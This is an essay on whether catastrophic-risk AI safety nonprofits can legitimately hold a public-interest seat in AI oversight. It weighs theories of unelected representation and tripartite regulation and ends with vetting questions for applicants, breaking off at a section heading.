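# Can catastrophic-risk safety organisations represent the public?

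## The organisations and why their standing is disputed

Catastrophic-risk organisations are nonprofits whose main purpose is to prevent human extinction or disasters of similar scale. The ones relevant here work mostly on artificial intelligence (AI). They study how advanced AI could cause such a disaster, test AI models for dangerous abilities, advise governments, pay for research and run campaigns. Many of them say this work serves humanity as a whole, or people not yet born, though no electorate chose them.

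That becomes a practical problem once a government wants an outside group to take part in oversight. Suppose an authority oversees the companies that build advanced AI, and the law gives it one public-interest seat to fill, a formal role in that oversight for a group outside both the state and the industry. A trade union, a consumer association or a civil liberties group might apply. A catastrophic-risk organisation also applies, and the authority has to decide whether it may hold the seat, and on what ground.

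### Existential risk, effective altruism and longtermism

The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the standard definition of an existential risk in 2002, as an outcome that "would either annihilate Earth-originating intelligent life or permanently and drastically curtail its potential" (quoted in *Ripples on the Great Sea of Life*, a history of the field by Beard and Torres, 2024).

Bostrom's definition of existential risk is hard to apply mainly because it covers curtailed potential as well as extinction. Extinction is easy enough to recognise, but what counts as curtailed potential depends on what one thinks humanity ought to become. Bostrom later defined this potential in terms of technological maturity, roughly the greatest productivity and control over nature that is physically feasible. Cremer and Kemp (2024) point out in *Democratising Risk* that people might live sustainably and equitably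 for the next billion years without major technical progress, and under Bostrom's definition this would be an existential catastrophe, in the same class as extinction by nuclear war. Bliss (2024) reports in *Existential Advocacy* that the United States Congress avoided this difficulty in the Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act of 2022 by defining existential risk in terms of human extinction alone. An authority should therefore ask its applicant early on which sense of existential risk it means.

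Effective altruism is a movement that uses evidence and calculation to find how to do the most good. It took shape around 2009, when the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord co-founded Giving What We Can, whose members give a substantial share of their income to the charities that do most for human well-being. Its followers compare causes by how important, neglected and tractable they are. At first they focused on malaria and other diseases of the poor. Later some argued for helping farm animals, and others for protecting the far future. AI ranked well on these criteria, more because few people were working on it, compared with nuclear war or climate change, than because everyone in the movement thought it the most likely cause of disaster. In this way the movement came to "shape and fund parts of the AI safety movement", according to *This obscure philosophy has become Trump's new AI bogeyman* (Scribner,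 2026), and American officials eventually attacked it by name.

Longtermism is the view that improving the long-run future, including the lives of people not yet born, is a key moral priority. The argument for it rests partly on expected value, which is the sum of each possible outcome's value multiplied by its probability. The astronomer Carl Sagan estimated that if humanity lasts another ten million years, about 500 trillion people may yet live. By that estimate, lowering the chance of extinction by one in a million would save 500 million lives in expectation. Few things a government can do for people alive today would save nearly as many. Strong longtermists conclude that, in at least some situations, we ought to choose whatever has the best expected effect on the long-run future, even if people now living would gain more from something else.

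One can fear extinction without any of this. Extinction would kill everyone alive, and Cremer and Kemp, severe critics of longtermism, think most moral theories give reason to prevent it.

The organisations grew up alongside these ideas. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute began in 2000 under another name, and Bostrom set up the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford in 2005 (it closed in 2024). Beard and Torres describe this early period as transhumanist: its leading figures hoped that technology would help people overcome their biological limits, but worried that the same technology might kill everyone first. Effective altruism then brought money and recruits. It supported the existing institutes and helped to found new ones, including the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk at Cambridge in 2012 and the Future of Life Institute in 2014. More recently, researchers from disaster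 studies and environmental science have joined the field, and many of them reject the idea that one should maximise future value. The authority therefore cannot infer much about an applicant's philosophy from its place in this field, and will have to ask.

### Four claims that people often confuse

An applicant can rest its case on four different claims, and both its friends and its critics tend to slide between them.

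Organisations sometimes make factual claims, for example that a certain model can guide a novice towards making a dangerous virus, or that a company's safety test misses a certain kind of deception. Evidence settles these claims, and they don't need anyone's consent. Whether they are true doesn't depend on how many members or donors the organisation has, although reliance on a single donor might be a reason to check its work.

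Advocates say what ought to happen, for example that developers should slow down or that the law should require tests before release. Anyone in a free society may do this. Advocates need arguments and perhaps supporters, but they do not need a mandate, because nobody is bound to obey them.

Speaking for living people is more demanding because the organisation claims that its position is in some sense theirs. That claim requires some link between the organisation and those people, such as an election, a paying membership or a way for them to object. Theories of unelected representation differ over which links are sufficient.

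The claim to act for future people is the strangest of the four, since no such link is possible. The claimant presents itself as a trustee, acting for the good of people who cannot instruct or dismiss it. One of the 53 people Bliss interviewed in and around the legal wing of the movement said that future generations "don't get to chime in because: no time travel".

The confusion does harm in an application. Expertise in how models fail isn't evidence of what the public wants done about those failures, and an organisation doesn't become expert by citing a poll that shows the public is worried. Neither the expertise nor the poll shows that the organisation understands what people in the year 2300 would want.

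### Six kinds of organisation

Research institutes, of which the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk is a current example, mainly claim expertise. In *An Anthology of Global Risk*, Beard and Hobson (2024) introduce a chapter on the centre's policy work that treats engagement with policy-makers as a core part of the research. They say such work should aim to spread power to more people, "not prioritising the interests of elite latter-day Noahs", meaning the few who would build an ark for themselves. The centre's researchers therefore claim to be democratic advocates as well as experts.

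Model evaluators, more than the other organisations, base their standing on what they know. METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a California nonprofit, measures what AI models can do on their own and whether those abilities could become dangerous. A measurement can be wrong, but it makes little sense to call it unrepresentative. But an evaluator that chooses to look for signs of a model escaping human control, and not for signs of discrimination or lost jobs, has ranked some public worries above others.

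Policy groups claim to be both experts and advocates. Cremer and Kemp's example is the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank that has brought the advice of prominent existential-risk scholars into the UK government. They add that its report *Future Proof* echoed Ord in recommending research into safe advanced AI rather than, for example, a moratorium or a survey of citizens. Lawyers in this part of the field often also claim to act for future people. The boldest version of the claim comes from an advocate in the same interviews, who called the work vitally important to "every person in the world today and every single future person".

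Public campaigns try to change opinion. In 2023 the Center for AI Safety, which also does research, published a one-sentence statement for experts and public figures to sign. It said that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be "a global priority", alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The three most-cited AI researchers signed. Their signatures are good evidence that the risk deserves serious attention, since that is a question of knowledge. But citation counts can't establish what the whole world should put first. On that point the statement is advocacy, though a reader could easily think it also represents the world's view.

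Volunteer movements can more naturally claim to speak for living people, because living people take part in them. The best-known is PauseAI, whose volunteers protest and write to legislators in favour of a halt to the training of the most powerful AI systems. Its supporters can certainly speak for themselves, but it is harder to say whether they speak for anyone who does not take part. The student "existential risks initiatives" that Bliss found at Stanford, Cambridge, Harvard and MIT also depend on enthusiasm, but they run reading groups, conferences and summer fellowships, which bring people into the field more than they put demands to a government.

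Grantmakers seldom apply for seats, but they help to decide who can. The most prominent one here is the American funder Coefficient Giving, which was called Open Philanthropy until November 2025 (Coefficient Giving, 2025). Its stated mission is "to help others as much as we can with the resources available to ...", where "others" could include almost anyone. Its *Who We Are* page names as its "founding and most significant partnership" the one with Good Ventures, a private foundation for which it acts as "outsourced foundation staff". Coefficient Giving therefore claims to know which causes make the best use of money, and it has a duty to a donor. Neither amounts to a claim to speak for the public, and its mission statement does not make one.

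### Tripartism and the power that comes with a seat

All this matters more because the best-known theory of such seats gives their holders much more than a chance to be heard. *Responsive Regulation* (Ayres and Braithwaite, 1992) starts from a dilemma. When the same inspectors deal with the same few firms year after year, the two sides learn to cooperate, which often gets better results than constant prosecution. But familiarity also leads to capture, in which the regulator comes to want what the firm wants, and sometimes to corruption. The usual remedies, rotating the inspectors and limiting their discretion, also destroy the cooperation.

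Their way out is tripartism: a public-interest group joins the regulator and the firm as a full third player. The group gets

- access to all the information that the regulator has;
- a seat at the table when regulator and firm make their deals;
- the same right as the regulator to sue or prosecute under the statute.

Their simplest example is workplace safety. Elected union safety representatives accompany the inspector around the factory, attend the meeting at the end, receive the report, and can take the employer to court themselves if they think the inspector has been too lenient.

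A small model shows why this should deter capture. Let α stand for the degree of capture, from 0 to 1. The regulator then acts as if its payoff were

α × (the firm's payoff) + (1 − α) × (the regulator's own payoff).

The variable α measures how closely the regulator shares the firm's view. At 0 the regulator cares only about the law's public aim, and at 1 it sees things exactly as the firm does. Lobbying raises α, and past some threshold the regulator lets the firm cheat. Suppose reaching that threshold costs the firm L. If N groups can also each enforce the law alone, the firm must bring all of them past the threshold too, since any group it hasn't won over can still go to court. If each group costs as much to win over as the regulator, the total cost rises from L to (N + 1) × L, while the profit from cheating stays the same.

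With one seat, N is 1, and the bill only doubles. The protection then depends heavily on what Ayres and Braithwaite call contestability. Rival groups must be ready to take the seat from a holder that has become too lenient, and rivals inside the group must be able to unseat its leaders. In Ayres and Braithwaite's simplest version, the chosen group elects its negotiator. A charity whose board appoints its own successors has no such election, which is a difficulty for many catastrophic-risk organisations whatever their views.

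Ayres and Braithwaite want the seat to go to the group best able to "contest" the public interest in a particular statute, and they say explicitly that it need not "represent" that interest. They would even consider an association of car rental firms to police the quality of cars. On this view, METR's skill or PauseAI's persistence might be enough to qualify. Legitimacy still matters, because the group that holds the seat sees information that others are not allowed to see, joins in bargains that affect others, and keeps every other applicant out. Their earlier article *Tripartism* (1991) concedes in a note that choosing the group "raises difficult issues of the legitimacy of exclusion", and passes on two suggested remedies. Political parties could state in their election platforms which groups they would privilege and on what terms. Alternatively, every citizen could receive a voucher to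 assign to a group, and the group that collected the most would get the seat.

Two further points from the theory bear on AI. First, Ayres and Braithwaite designed tripartism for applying laws that a legislature has already settled, and thought a single group too narrow a basis for making the rules themselves. An authority that is still deciding which AI systems are too dangerous to release is making rules. Second, some groups are zealous. Some prefer a glorious defeat to a useful compromise, and some hold that no benefit could justify a particular loss. An organisation that multiplies small probabilities by 500 trillion lives may often take the latter view. Ayres and Braithwaite reply in *Responsive Regulation* that exclusion breeds zeal, because groups without power can offer their members only symbolic victories, and that a real share in decisions tends to cure it. That seems plausible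 for a trade union, which can win better wages and safety for its members. It is less obvious for a group that works to prevent a catastrophe, because its members would not see a comparable gain if it succeeded.

*Self‐interest and responsive regulation*, a critique of the book, argues that it underestimates the many ways in which interest groups exert influence, and that giving such groups regulatory powers is therefore unlikely to serve the general welfare. If that is right, the character of the group given those powers matters even more.

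### The charges against them

Critics bring two main charges, and each deserves its strongest form.

One objection is that these organisations belong to an unrepresentative elite. Cremer and Kemp borrow a definition of an elite as a group with decision-making power that would be unlikely to result from picking people at random from the population. The field is concentrated in Oxford, Cambridge and the San Francisco Bay Area. Its founding ideas combine transhumanism, strong longtermism and total utilitarianism, the doctrine that we should maximise the sum of well-being, in part by bringing more happy people into existence. Total utilitarianism is a minority view even among philosophers. In one survey, fewer than a quarter accepted consequentialism, the much broader family of theories that includes utilitarianism.

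The charge could stand even if these ideas were true, because decisions about catastrophic risk depend on values. Bostrom has explored whether preventing some future catastrophe might require surveillance of everyone everywhere. Some people would accept that surveillance, while others would consider it a catastrophe in itself. A transhumanist sees a long delay in technology as a danger, but many others would be relieved by it. Measurement cannot settle such questions, so whoever answers them on humanity's behalf is choosing among futures for people who never agreed to the choice. The critics add that being scholars is no defence, since their ideas have already reached a report of the UN Secretary-General and a British prime minister.

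The other charge concerns the field's dependence on a few very rich people, who pay for much of its work. Cremer and Kemp note that such donors often hold advisory positions as well. One couple, Cari Tuna and the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz, created Good Ventures (GiveWell, 2017), the foundation behind Coefficient Giving's main partnership. Even without bribery, an institute, a policy group and a campaign that share a funder may be less independent of one another than they look, and their staff may know without being told which conclusions would be unwelcome. Beard and Torres, writing from inside the field, suggest that researchers may have held back criticism for fear that funding would go elsewhere. The grantmaker may also have interests in the companies under oversight. According to Scribner, Open Philanthropy reportedly gave OpenAI $30 million in 2017. Relying on a few donors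 also makes the field's funding fragile. Sam Bankman-Fried, founder of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, pledged a large part of his fortune to the cause before he was convicted of fraud, and Bliss describes a steep fall in the field's funding afterwards.

The two charges are more serious together. Members of a union with unrepresentative leaders can still vote them out or stop paying dues, and a charity with one donor may still hold views that most people share. If an applicant has both unrepresentative leaders and a single donor, the public cannot remove its leaders or withdraw its funding, and the rivals that should be ready to take its seat may be seeking money from the same donor.

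## Choosing a standard for spokespeople nobody elected

In September 2000, after a year of protests at meetings of the World Trade Organization and the World Bank, *The Economist* ran a story about the protest groups titled "Angry and effective". The groups said they were acting for the people, especially the world's poor. *The Economist* answered that governments say the same and, in the West at least, have to face voters. It asked, "Who elected Oxfam?" It also doubted that the activists were helping, since a poor country that imposes higher labour standards may lose its factories.

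Montanaro (2017), in *Who Elected Oxfam?*, argues that an organisation can earn a representative's standing without an election. Salkin (2021), in *Democracy within, justice without*, holds that an audience makes someone a spokesperson by treating them as one, and that the spokesperson then has duties to the people they are taken to speak for. Rubenstein (2014), in *The Misuse of Power, Not Bad Representation*, thinks advocates should be judged by how they use their power rather than by whether they were elected. An authority filling a public-interest seat has to choose among these standards or combine them, because they would admit different applicants.

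### What people mean by "represent"

Much of the disagreement arises because "representation" has several meanings. Most theorists still start from Hanna Pitkin's *The Concept of Representation* (1967), and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Political Representation* sets out the kinds of representation she distinguishes and the test for each.

Authorisation is the process by which a representative gets the position. One can check whether the process was proper, but that reveals nothing about how well the representative then behaves. Accountability is the ability of constituents to punish a representative who ignores their wishes, and again one can check only whether the means exist and whether the representative responds. Likeness, which Pitkin called descriptive representation, is a matter of how closely representatives resemble the people they stand for in looks, interests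 or experience. Acting for others, or substantive representation, is about whether the policies a representative advances serve those people's interests. (Pitkin also discussed symbolic representation, where the test is simply how far the represented accept the representative.)

An organisation might press for safety tests before any company releases a powerful AI model. The public didn't authorise it to act on their behalf and can't dismiss it, and its staff may not resemble the public much. Yet if the danger is real, the tests may well serve everyone's interests. Defenders and critics may agree on all these facts and still disagree about whether the organisation represents the public, because defenders will emphasise the public's interests while critics will emphasise authorisation, accountability and resemblance. Pitkin thought people could partly settle such disputes by making clear which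 sense of "represent" they meant.

Whether an unelected organisation acts for the public depends partly on how the public's interests are measured, and theorists disagree about that. Some go by the preferences people express, and others by an objective standard. Safety tests harm people who want faster progress and don't fear the risk if stated preferences are the measure, but under an objective standard the same tests might benefit them by saving their lives.

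Accountability is ambiguous too. Jane Mansbridge separates giving an account of one's actions from facing punishment for them, and doubts that accountability should rely mainly on punishment. She argues that when an agent already wants what the principal wants, choosing the agent carefully is more efficient than watching and punishing it afterwards. A catastrophic-risk organisation could borrow this argument to claim that it needs no close supervision because nobody cares more about preventing extinction. But in Mansbridge's model, the people whose interests are at stake choose the agent. An authority that chooses for them can only guess whether the organisation shares their other aims, such as cheap medicine or a free press.

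### Claims and the people they portray

Pitkin largely took the represented as given, with interests that a representative could discover and serve. Saward (2006), in *The Representative Claim*, objects that representatives always portray their constituents selectively, as a certain kind of people with certain needs. He therefore treats representation as a claim that somebody makes, whereas others had treated it as a fact that an election produces.

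Saward breaks such a claim into five parts. A maker presents a subject to an audience as standing for an object, which is related to a referent. Suppose a campaign's press office (the maker) tells the authority (the audience) that the campaign (the subject) stands for a humanity that wants above all to survive (the object). The referent is the actual eight billion people, who want many things.

The scheme is useful here because it separates the object, which is the group as portrayed, from the referent, which is the actual group. Mission statements usually portray "humanity" as a single being with one overriding interest. Someone else could as fairly portray it as many people with competing interests, some of whom need new drugs soon and would accept more risk to get them.

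People may also fail to recognise themselves in a claimant's description of them. In Saward's example, Michael Howard led Britain's Conservatives into the 2005 election describing the public as deeply worried about immigration, and a large part of the public did not accept that description. People can always "read back" a claim, in Saward's phrase, by disputing it and asking who the claimant is to tell them what they want. But a claimant can also silence the people described, by speaking in their place or by making their absence from politics look necessary, and well-connected minorities are best placed to do this.

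Saward describes how representation works and deliberately puts off the question of which claims to represent people are good. That leaves a regulator without a standard for judging them, since it can accept a bad claim as easily as a good one. The regulator also can't count its own acceptance in an applicant's favour while it is still deciding. Acceptance by the people the applicant claims to represent would mean more, but they have to hear the claim before they can dispute it.

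### Standing without a vote

Montanaro wants criteria for telling good claims from bad, and starts from the weaknesses of elections. A voter has one vote to respond to everything in a party's programme. Winner-takes-all systems can leave a majority without a representative of their choice, and electoral districts stop at national borders even though many decisions affect people beyond them. In her doctoral thesis, *The democratic legitimacy of 'self-appointed' representatives*, she had based the case on the common democratic principle that people should have some say in collective decisions that may affect them.

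If a company in San Francisco releases an AI model that helps someone start an epidemic, people in Lagos may die of it, and they have no vote in California or Washington. An organisation that ignores borders could speak for them when no elected body will.

According to Montanaro, someone becomes a self-appointed representative when they claim to represent others and the relevant decision-makers recognise the claim. She distinguishes the claimed constituency, the people the representative speaks for, from the authorising constituency, those who can approve the representative's conduct and demand answers. The musician Bono, who lobbied G8 leaders to cancel debt, claimed to speak for Africans suffering from poverty and disease, but the more than seven million members of his organisation, ONE, authorised him. If few of those members were poor Africans, his two constituencies did not match.

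People can therefore authorise an organisation to represent them by joining it, giving it money or otherwise backing its claim to do so. They can hold it to account by making demands as members or by criticising it in public. Public criticism can damage self-appointed representatives because they rely on publicity and persuasion and cannot coerce anyone. Montanaro also includes what she calls discursive exit, in which people who never joined an organisation, and so cannot resign from it, declare that it doesn't speak for them.

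It matters a great deal who can hold an organisation to account. *Political Representation* lists seven mechanisms that Ruth Grant and Robert Keohane identified for holding international bodies to account, including the withholding of money by funders, assessment by peers and the fear of a bad reputation. A catastrophic-risk organisation could face all three and still answer to almost nobody in the constituency it claims to represent, if its funders, peers and the people whose good opinion it needs all come from the same field.

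Montanaro concedes that self-appointed representation can go wrong, with skewed, surrogate or failed outcomes. The outcome is skewed when an organisation answers faithfully to the people it speaks for, but they already have plenty of power, so an unequal system becomes more unequal. It is surrogate when the organisation does good for people who have no control over it, while donors act as sympathetic proxies for them. That may be welcome, but it isn't recognisably democratic. The outcome is failed when the people the organisation claims to speak for get neither control nor benefit.

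Despite these dangers, she calls such bodies representatives because the word carries obligations. An organisation that thinks of itself only as a charity or a campaign will tend to look after its members, board and donors first. Decision-makers do little to correct this. The European Commission, for example, invites civil society groups into its policy-making, partly to make up for weak control by voters, but does not ask them to show that they represent those whose interests they advocate.

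Any organisation that claims to represent all of humanity fails Montanaro's test of a match, so if passing it were required, no organisation could represent humanity. The test works better as a measure of the gap between the people an organisation claims to speak for and the people who have a real say in what it does. An organisation can narrow that gap by giving more people a say or by claiming to speak for fewer.

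### From an audience's treatment to a representative's duties

Salkin starts a step earlier, with how someone becomes an informal political representative. A person or group becomes one when an audience treats them as speaking or acting for someone else, which Salkin calls audience uptake, and nobody has elected them or selected them by a systematic procedure. This makes them a representative whether or not they want to be, and announcing that they are one isn't enough without the uptake.

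Her main example is Booker T. Washington, who addressed an audience of Black and white Southerners in Atlanta in 1895. The politician Rufus Bullock introduced him as "a representative of Negro enterprise and Negro civilization". In the speech, Washington promised white Southerners the patient help of Black Americans, ten million people who had not chosen him as their representative. Later, two presidents asked his advice on race relations, and even W. E. B. Du Bois, one of his most persistent critics, acknowledged him as the one recognised spokesman of his people.

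Representatives can be more or less formal, and Salkin distinguishes four respects in which they differ.

- Authorisation is formal if it follows a codified, reliable and repeatable procedure, such as an election.
- Group membership is formal if one can say accurately who belongs to the group.
- Accountability is formal if there is a dependable way to sanction or remove the representative. Protest and public disavowal are informal kinds.
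- Norms are formal if written rules govern how the representative deals with the represented.

Formality and public involvement usually go together, though they need not. A law that created a public-interest seat could make its holder more formal in most respects by providing a published selection procedure, grounds for removal and a code of conduct. But the authority would then select and remove the holder, who would look much like a formal representative even though the public had no more part in the process than before.

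Informal representatives are dangerous to the people they speak for, and Salkin collects the sceptics' complaints. Nobody authorises them or can reliably hold them to account. They may misjudge people's interests, overlook lives unlike their own, or give the impression that everyone in the group thinks alike. They may concede too much, make promises for others, or draw attention only to themselves. Where an oppressed group has hardly anyone else to speak for it, its members are at the representative's mercy, because the representative has great influence over how others see the group, need not fear dismissal, and knows that the group relies on them.

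Her remedy starts from two duties that everybody has, not to contribute to the oppression of others and to work to end it. For an informal representative, the first becomes a set of duties she calls "democracy within". The representative should consult the represented, welcome their criticism, tell them what is being done in their name and why, and train rivals and successors so that the group does not depend on one voice. She asks representatives to make their best efforts to do this. About 40,000 Black residents of Montgomery, Alabama, rode the city's buses in 1955, and nobody expected Martin Luther King and the other organisers of the bus boycott to interview them all. They consulted community leaders as proxies, and King drove through the streets on the first morning to see how many people had stayed off the buses.

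For a spokesperson, the duty to work against oppression becomes a duty to use the role to advance the group's aims, which Salkin calls "justice without". She doesn't list everything this duty requires, because what a representative should say, and to whom, depends on the group. Someone who speaks for a little-known group should at least make its existence known, while a spokesperson for homeless people may do better to keep their whereabouts from the police.

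Sometimes the two sets of duties conflict. King and his colleagues met privately with the mayor and the bus company on 8 December 1955. Those talks failed, but Salkin imagines that they had produced a good offer that would lapse if King took it back to the riders. She thinks he should generally consult them anyway, because settling people's affairs for them, even well, treats them as objects to manage. She allows exceptions where the group has already given its backing, where it has other spokespeople, and, rarely, where its situation is dire.

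Catastrophic-risk organisations are more likely than most to plead a dire situation, since many of them think everyone may die. Salkin accepts this plea only if the need for rescue is real and urgent, the group relies on this representative in particular, and the representative then seeks the group's approval without delay. A representative who mistakenly thinks these conditions hold has wronged the group. The Reverend L. Roy Bennett, chairing a planning meeting in Montgomery, declared that it was time to act and refused to take questions, but gave way when the community leaders present protested fiercely. An organisation that holds a seat for years will find it hard to argue that it never had time to consult anyone.

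### Whether "humanity" is that kind of group

Salkin built her account for groups kept out of ordinary politics by oppression or unjust exclusion. Humanity as a whole is not such a group, since many people can vote out their governments and nobody outside humanity oppresses it. If informal representation is meant to end the oppression of the people represented, it is unclear what "justice without" could require when representatives speak for everybody.

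Salkin discusses people who are not oppressed only in her notes. She writes that informal representatives can be valuable to them too, though for different reasons. She worries less about the imbalance between these people and their representative, because they don't need the representative to make up for their exclusion from lawmaking. On its own, this would suggest that someone who speaks for humanity owes it less than King owed the bus riders.

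That conclusion is too hasty for an organisation that holds a seat. Most of the sceptics' complaints apply to representatives in general, and few labels are more homogenising than "humanity". How far the public depends on a representative also varies with the setting. People can argue about AI at elections and in newspapers without anyone's help. But if the seat's holder sees confidential test results and joins closed negotiations, as under tripartism, outsiders have to rely on it for much of what happens there. The seat then creates much of the imbalance that Salkin's duties of consultation, openness and non-reliance are meant to correct, so those duties should apply to its holder.

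The outward duties are harder to transfer. Preventing catastrophe is the obvious substitute for ending oppression, but it gives a representative much less guidance. It is fairly clear from an oppressed group's situation what has to end, whereas people who all want to avoid extinction still disagree about what to give up for it. A representative of humanity therefore needs to consult more than the representative of a group with a clear grievance. Humanity also includes many oppressed groups, and anyone who speaks for humanity owes those groups every duty on Salkin's list. The account fits people not yet born worst, because they can't criticise a representative or approve its actions.

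### The conflict-minerals clause

Rubenstein's alternative grew out of a case in which two advocacy organisations held something close to a seat in policymaking. On 21 July 2010 President Obama signed the Dodd-Frank Act, a large reform of American financial law. Section 1502 of the act, which dealt with the war in the Democratic Republic of Congo, required companies to show that their minerals did not come from Congo or, if they did, that the trade had not contributed to the conflict. ENOUGH, an American organisation, and Global Witness, a British one, led the campaign for the clause, and according to Rubenstein they wrote it with the activist John Prendergast. They also helped shape the list of speakers for a public discussion on implementing it, which the Securities and Exchange Commission, the American financial regulator, held in October 2011. ENOUGH says it had no part in that event,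 though several of its staff attended.

Before the Act passed, academics and activists in both countries argued that minerals played only a small part in driving the war. They also warned that mining companies would leave Congo to avoid the cost of compliance, putting tens of thousands of miners out of work. Rubenstein judges that these predictions largely came true. Congolese civil society groups estimated that the clause had significantly harmed between 5 and 12 million people, counting miners and their dependants.

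ENOUGH disputes that judgement, although its own report of August 2012 was only somewhat positive. Rubenstein gives more weight to the critics, partly because the two organisations had financial and institutional reasons to keep believing that minerals drove the war. But her evidence ends in 2013, and much of it comes from blog posts. It shows fairly well who wrote the law and who was missing from the discussion, but she accepts that it is weaker on how much harm the law did.

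### Judging advocates by their use of power

Rubenstein resists the simple verdict that ENOUGH and Global Witness represented Congolese miners badly. People would first have to agree that the two organisations were representing anyone, and the available tests conflict: whether the organisation says so, whether its audience thinks so, or whether it told third parties what some group wants. Much of what advocates do isn't representation on any of these tests, such as supplying local groups with information, pressing governments to keep election promises and changing what a debate is about. When advocates do represent distant people, they tend to be mediocre at it, because those people cannot punish them and the advocates often know little about local conditions. Telling a mediocre representative to represent as well as possible may be bad advice if it should instead step back and help a better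 one.

Aid charities prefer to call themselves partners of the poor, but Rubenstein isn't satisfied with that either. If partnership means that each side contributes its own strengths indefinitely, the term hides the possibility that the outsider is second-best. Oxfam Canada was more candid, writing in its policy about making Oxfam redundant. Rubenstein finds that attractive but doubts that it counts as partnership.

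She proposes instead to treat advocacy as the exercise of quasi-governmental power, meaning power to shape what coercive institutions do, either directly or through public opinion. Advocates should avoid misusing that power, and she describes four ways they tend to misuse it.

Unelected spokespeople may damage the basic interests of poor and marginalised people. Almost every policy hurts someone a little, so Rubenstein rules out only significant damage to any such person's basic interests, and adds that the expected benefits to poor and marginalised groups must outweigh the expected harms. If the critics are right about the lost livelihoods, Section 1502 failed this test. Careful preparation is only a rough guide to whether the result will be good. Global Witness posted several studies of the region, including a survey of seven mining communities, and may still have caused this damage.

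Unelected spokespeople may displace the people they speak for, or others with a better claim to speak for them. By writing the text of Section 1502 and influencing the list of speakers, the two organisations helped to keep out people who disagreed with them, and this would be true even if the law had done only good. Congolese organisations also lost a chance to gain experience and contacts. Eric Kajemba, a Congolese civil society leader, admitted that local groups had problems but said that some were trying to do good work.

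Advocates may gain or keep a capacity for arbitrary interference, meaning that they can greatly affect others without being pressed to take them into account. Rubenstein counts this as a misuse, though a milder one, even if the advocates never act on it. Kajemba said that Congolese groups were not happy with ENOUGH or Global Witness but were ready to work with them because they were "very influential". Groups in that position have a reason to flatter the powerful and keep their objections to themselves.

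Finally, they may make what Rubenstein calls a lowball offer, a deal that leaves the weaker party better off than no deal would, but that it would have refused in fairer circumstances. Her possible example is a report on public health insurance in Ghana, which Oxfam and three local organisations published in March 2011. The report said the scheme might cover as little as 18 per cent of the population, while official figures implied 62 per cent. Oxfam helped to pay for the work. If the Ghanaian groups accepted terms they would have refused if they had had their own money, Oxfam took advantage of an old injustice, even though everyone gained. An Oxfam official said the partners had worked as equals, and Rubenstein leaves the question open. She asks advocates only to be wary of lowball offers, because they sometimes serve poor people well.

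She also contrasts Ghana with Congo. In Ghana, the insurance authority attacked the report, the World Bank published its own study, and Ghanaians debated the report in public. The authority eventually changed its counting method and arrived at a much lower figure. Officials and the World Bank kept calling the report Oxfam's, which may have drawn attention away from its Ghanaian co-authors. But Oxfam could not impose much on a stable democracy with active organisations of its own. So an advocate's ability to misuse power depends partly on who else is present to contradict it, and when there is only one seat, the authority that chooses who fills it has a lot of influence over who that is.

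Rubenstein draws her principles from two cases and only suspects that they extend beyond international charities. The extension seems fair, because a catastrophic-risk organisation with a seat fits her definition of quasi-governmental power at least as well as most charities do. But her principles cover only what a seat-holder must not do, so they can't help an authority choose between two applicants who would both behave well. The authority would want to know which applicant has the better link to the public, which is again a question about representation.

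### "We never claimed to represent anyone"

Most aid charities deny that they represent the poor. In one survey that Rubenstein cites, fewer than a tenth claimed to speak for the global South or its organisations, and when she searched the websites of 15 of the largest charities in 2012, she found none that claimed to represent poor people. A catastrophic-risk organisation that presents itself as an expert can make the same denial, but how convincing it is depends on the theory of representation.

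The organisation agrees that nobody authorised it, and so in effect admits that it fails Pitkin's tests of authorisation and accountability. It must then seek the seat on some ground other than representing the public.

Saward would be less easily satisfied by an organisation's denial that it represents the public, because would-be representatives often imply their claims. An organisation that tells a minister what humanity needs is describing humanity and presenting itself as the one who understands it, and a disclaimer doesn't undo that. An evaluator that reports only its test results hardly describes the public at all, so it can more honestly deny representing it.

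Montanaro's account can cover people who deny representing others, even though it refers to people who claim to do so. As Rubenstein notes, Montanaro's earlier work describes the activity as aiming to give a constituency political presence before an audience, and people can do that without calling it representation.

Salkin argues that an organisation that ministers treat as the voice of humanity has a representative's duties, even if it denies being a representative. This makes representation depend entirely on the audience, an objection that Rubenstein raises against a similar theory. She adds that some audiences may think an organisation is an especially good representative because it is too humble to claim to be one. An authority can guard against this by stating in writing the capacity in which it is listening to a seat-holder.

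The denial does not affect Rubenstein's own argument. ENOUGH and Global Witness could say that they had merely given an expert opinion on American legislation, which would answer the charge that they failed in a representative's duties. But the complaint about displacement is that they helped to shut out people with a better claim to speak, and they had a duty not to do that whether or not they claimed any role.

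Rubenstein's test should therefore apply to every applicant for a seat, including one that claims only expertise. The more demanding tests of Montanaro and Salkin apply to the extent that an applicant claims to speak for people, or the authority intends to treat it as doing so. None of this requires an election, but when an organisation speaks in the name of living people, they must have some way to answer it.

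### Questions to put to an applicant

An authority can turn this standard into six questions.

1. Who belongs to the organisation and who leads it, and would their differences from the public affect the judgements they would make in the seat?
2. Who pays for it, and could those people in practice take the public's place as the ones to whom it answers?
3. When it says what people want, do they in fact want it, and has it asked them?
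4. If it claims to act for people not yet born, who can check that claim, given that they cannot?
5. Whose basic interests could its proposals damage, and whom would it keep out of the room, especially people with a better claim to speak?
6. Who could demand its reasons, overrule it or take the seat away, and do any of them come from outside its own circle?

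## Checking who belongs to these organisations

An authority can find out who belongs to an applicant organisation, and who leads it, by counting people. It first has to choose whom to count and which population to compare them with, and either choice can change the result.

### Whom to count, and against which population

An organisation may have thousands of supporters, thirty staff, a board of seven and three people who in practice decide its position on AI. These groups can be made up of quite different kinds of people. The three who decide the position matter most for a public-interest seat, because they will read the confidential test results and accept or refuse the bargains. The board matters nearly as much if it can dismiss them. Supporters matter less, unless they vote on policy or the applicant claims to speak for them.

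The authority should compare an applicant with the people it claims to speak for. These may be the British public, or all of humanity, more than four-fifths of whom live in low- and middle-income countries. Applicants may prefer to be compared with people who hold the relevant degrees. That comparison can show whether an organisation recruits fairly from qualified people, but even one that does so perfectly could differ greatly from the public.

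The arithmetic is simple:

representation ratio = a group's share of the organisation ÷ its share of the population.

A ratio of 1 means the group is as common in the organisation as outside it. A ratio of 2 means it is twice as common as it would be, on average, in a random draw. Cremer and Kemp borrow a definition of an elite that uses the same comparison.

### The 2024 survey of effective altruists

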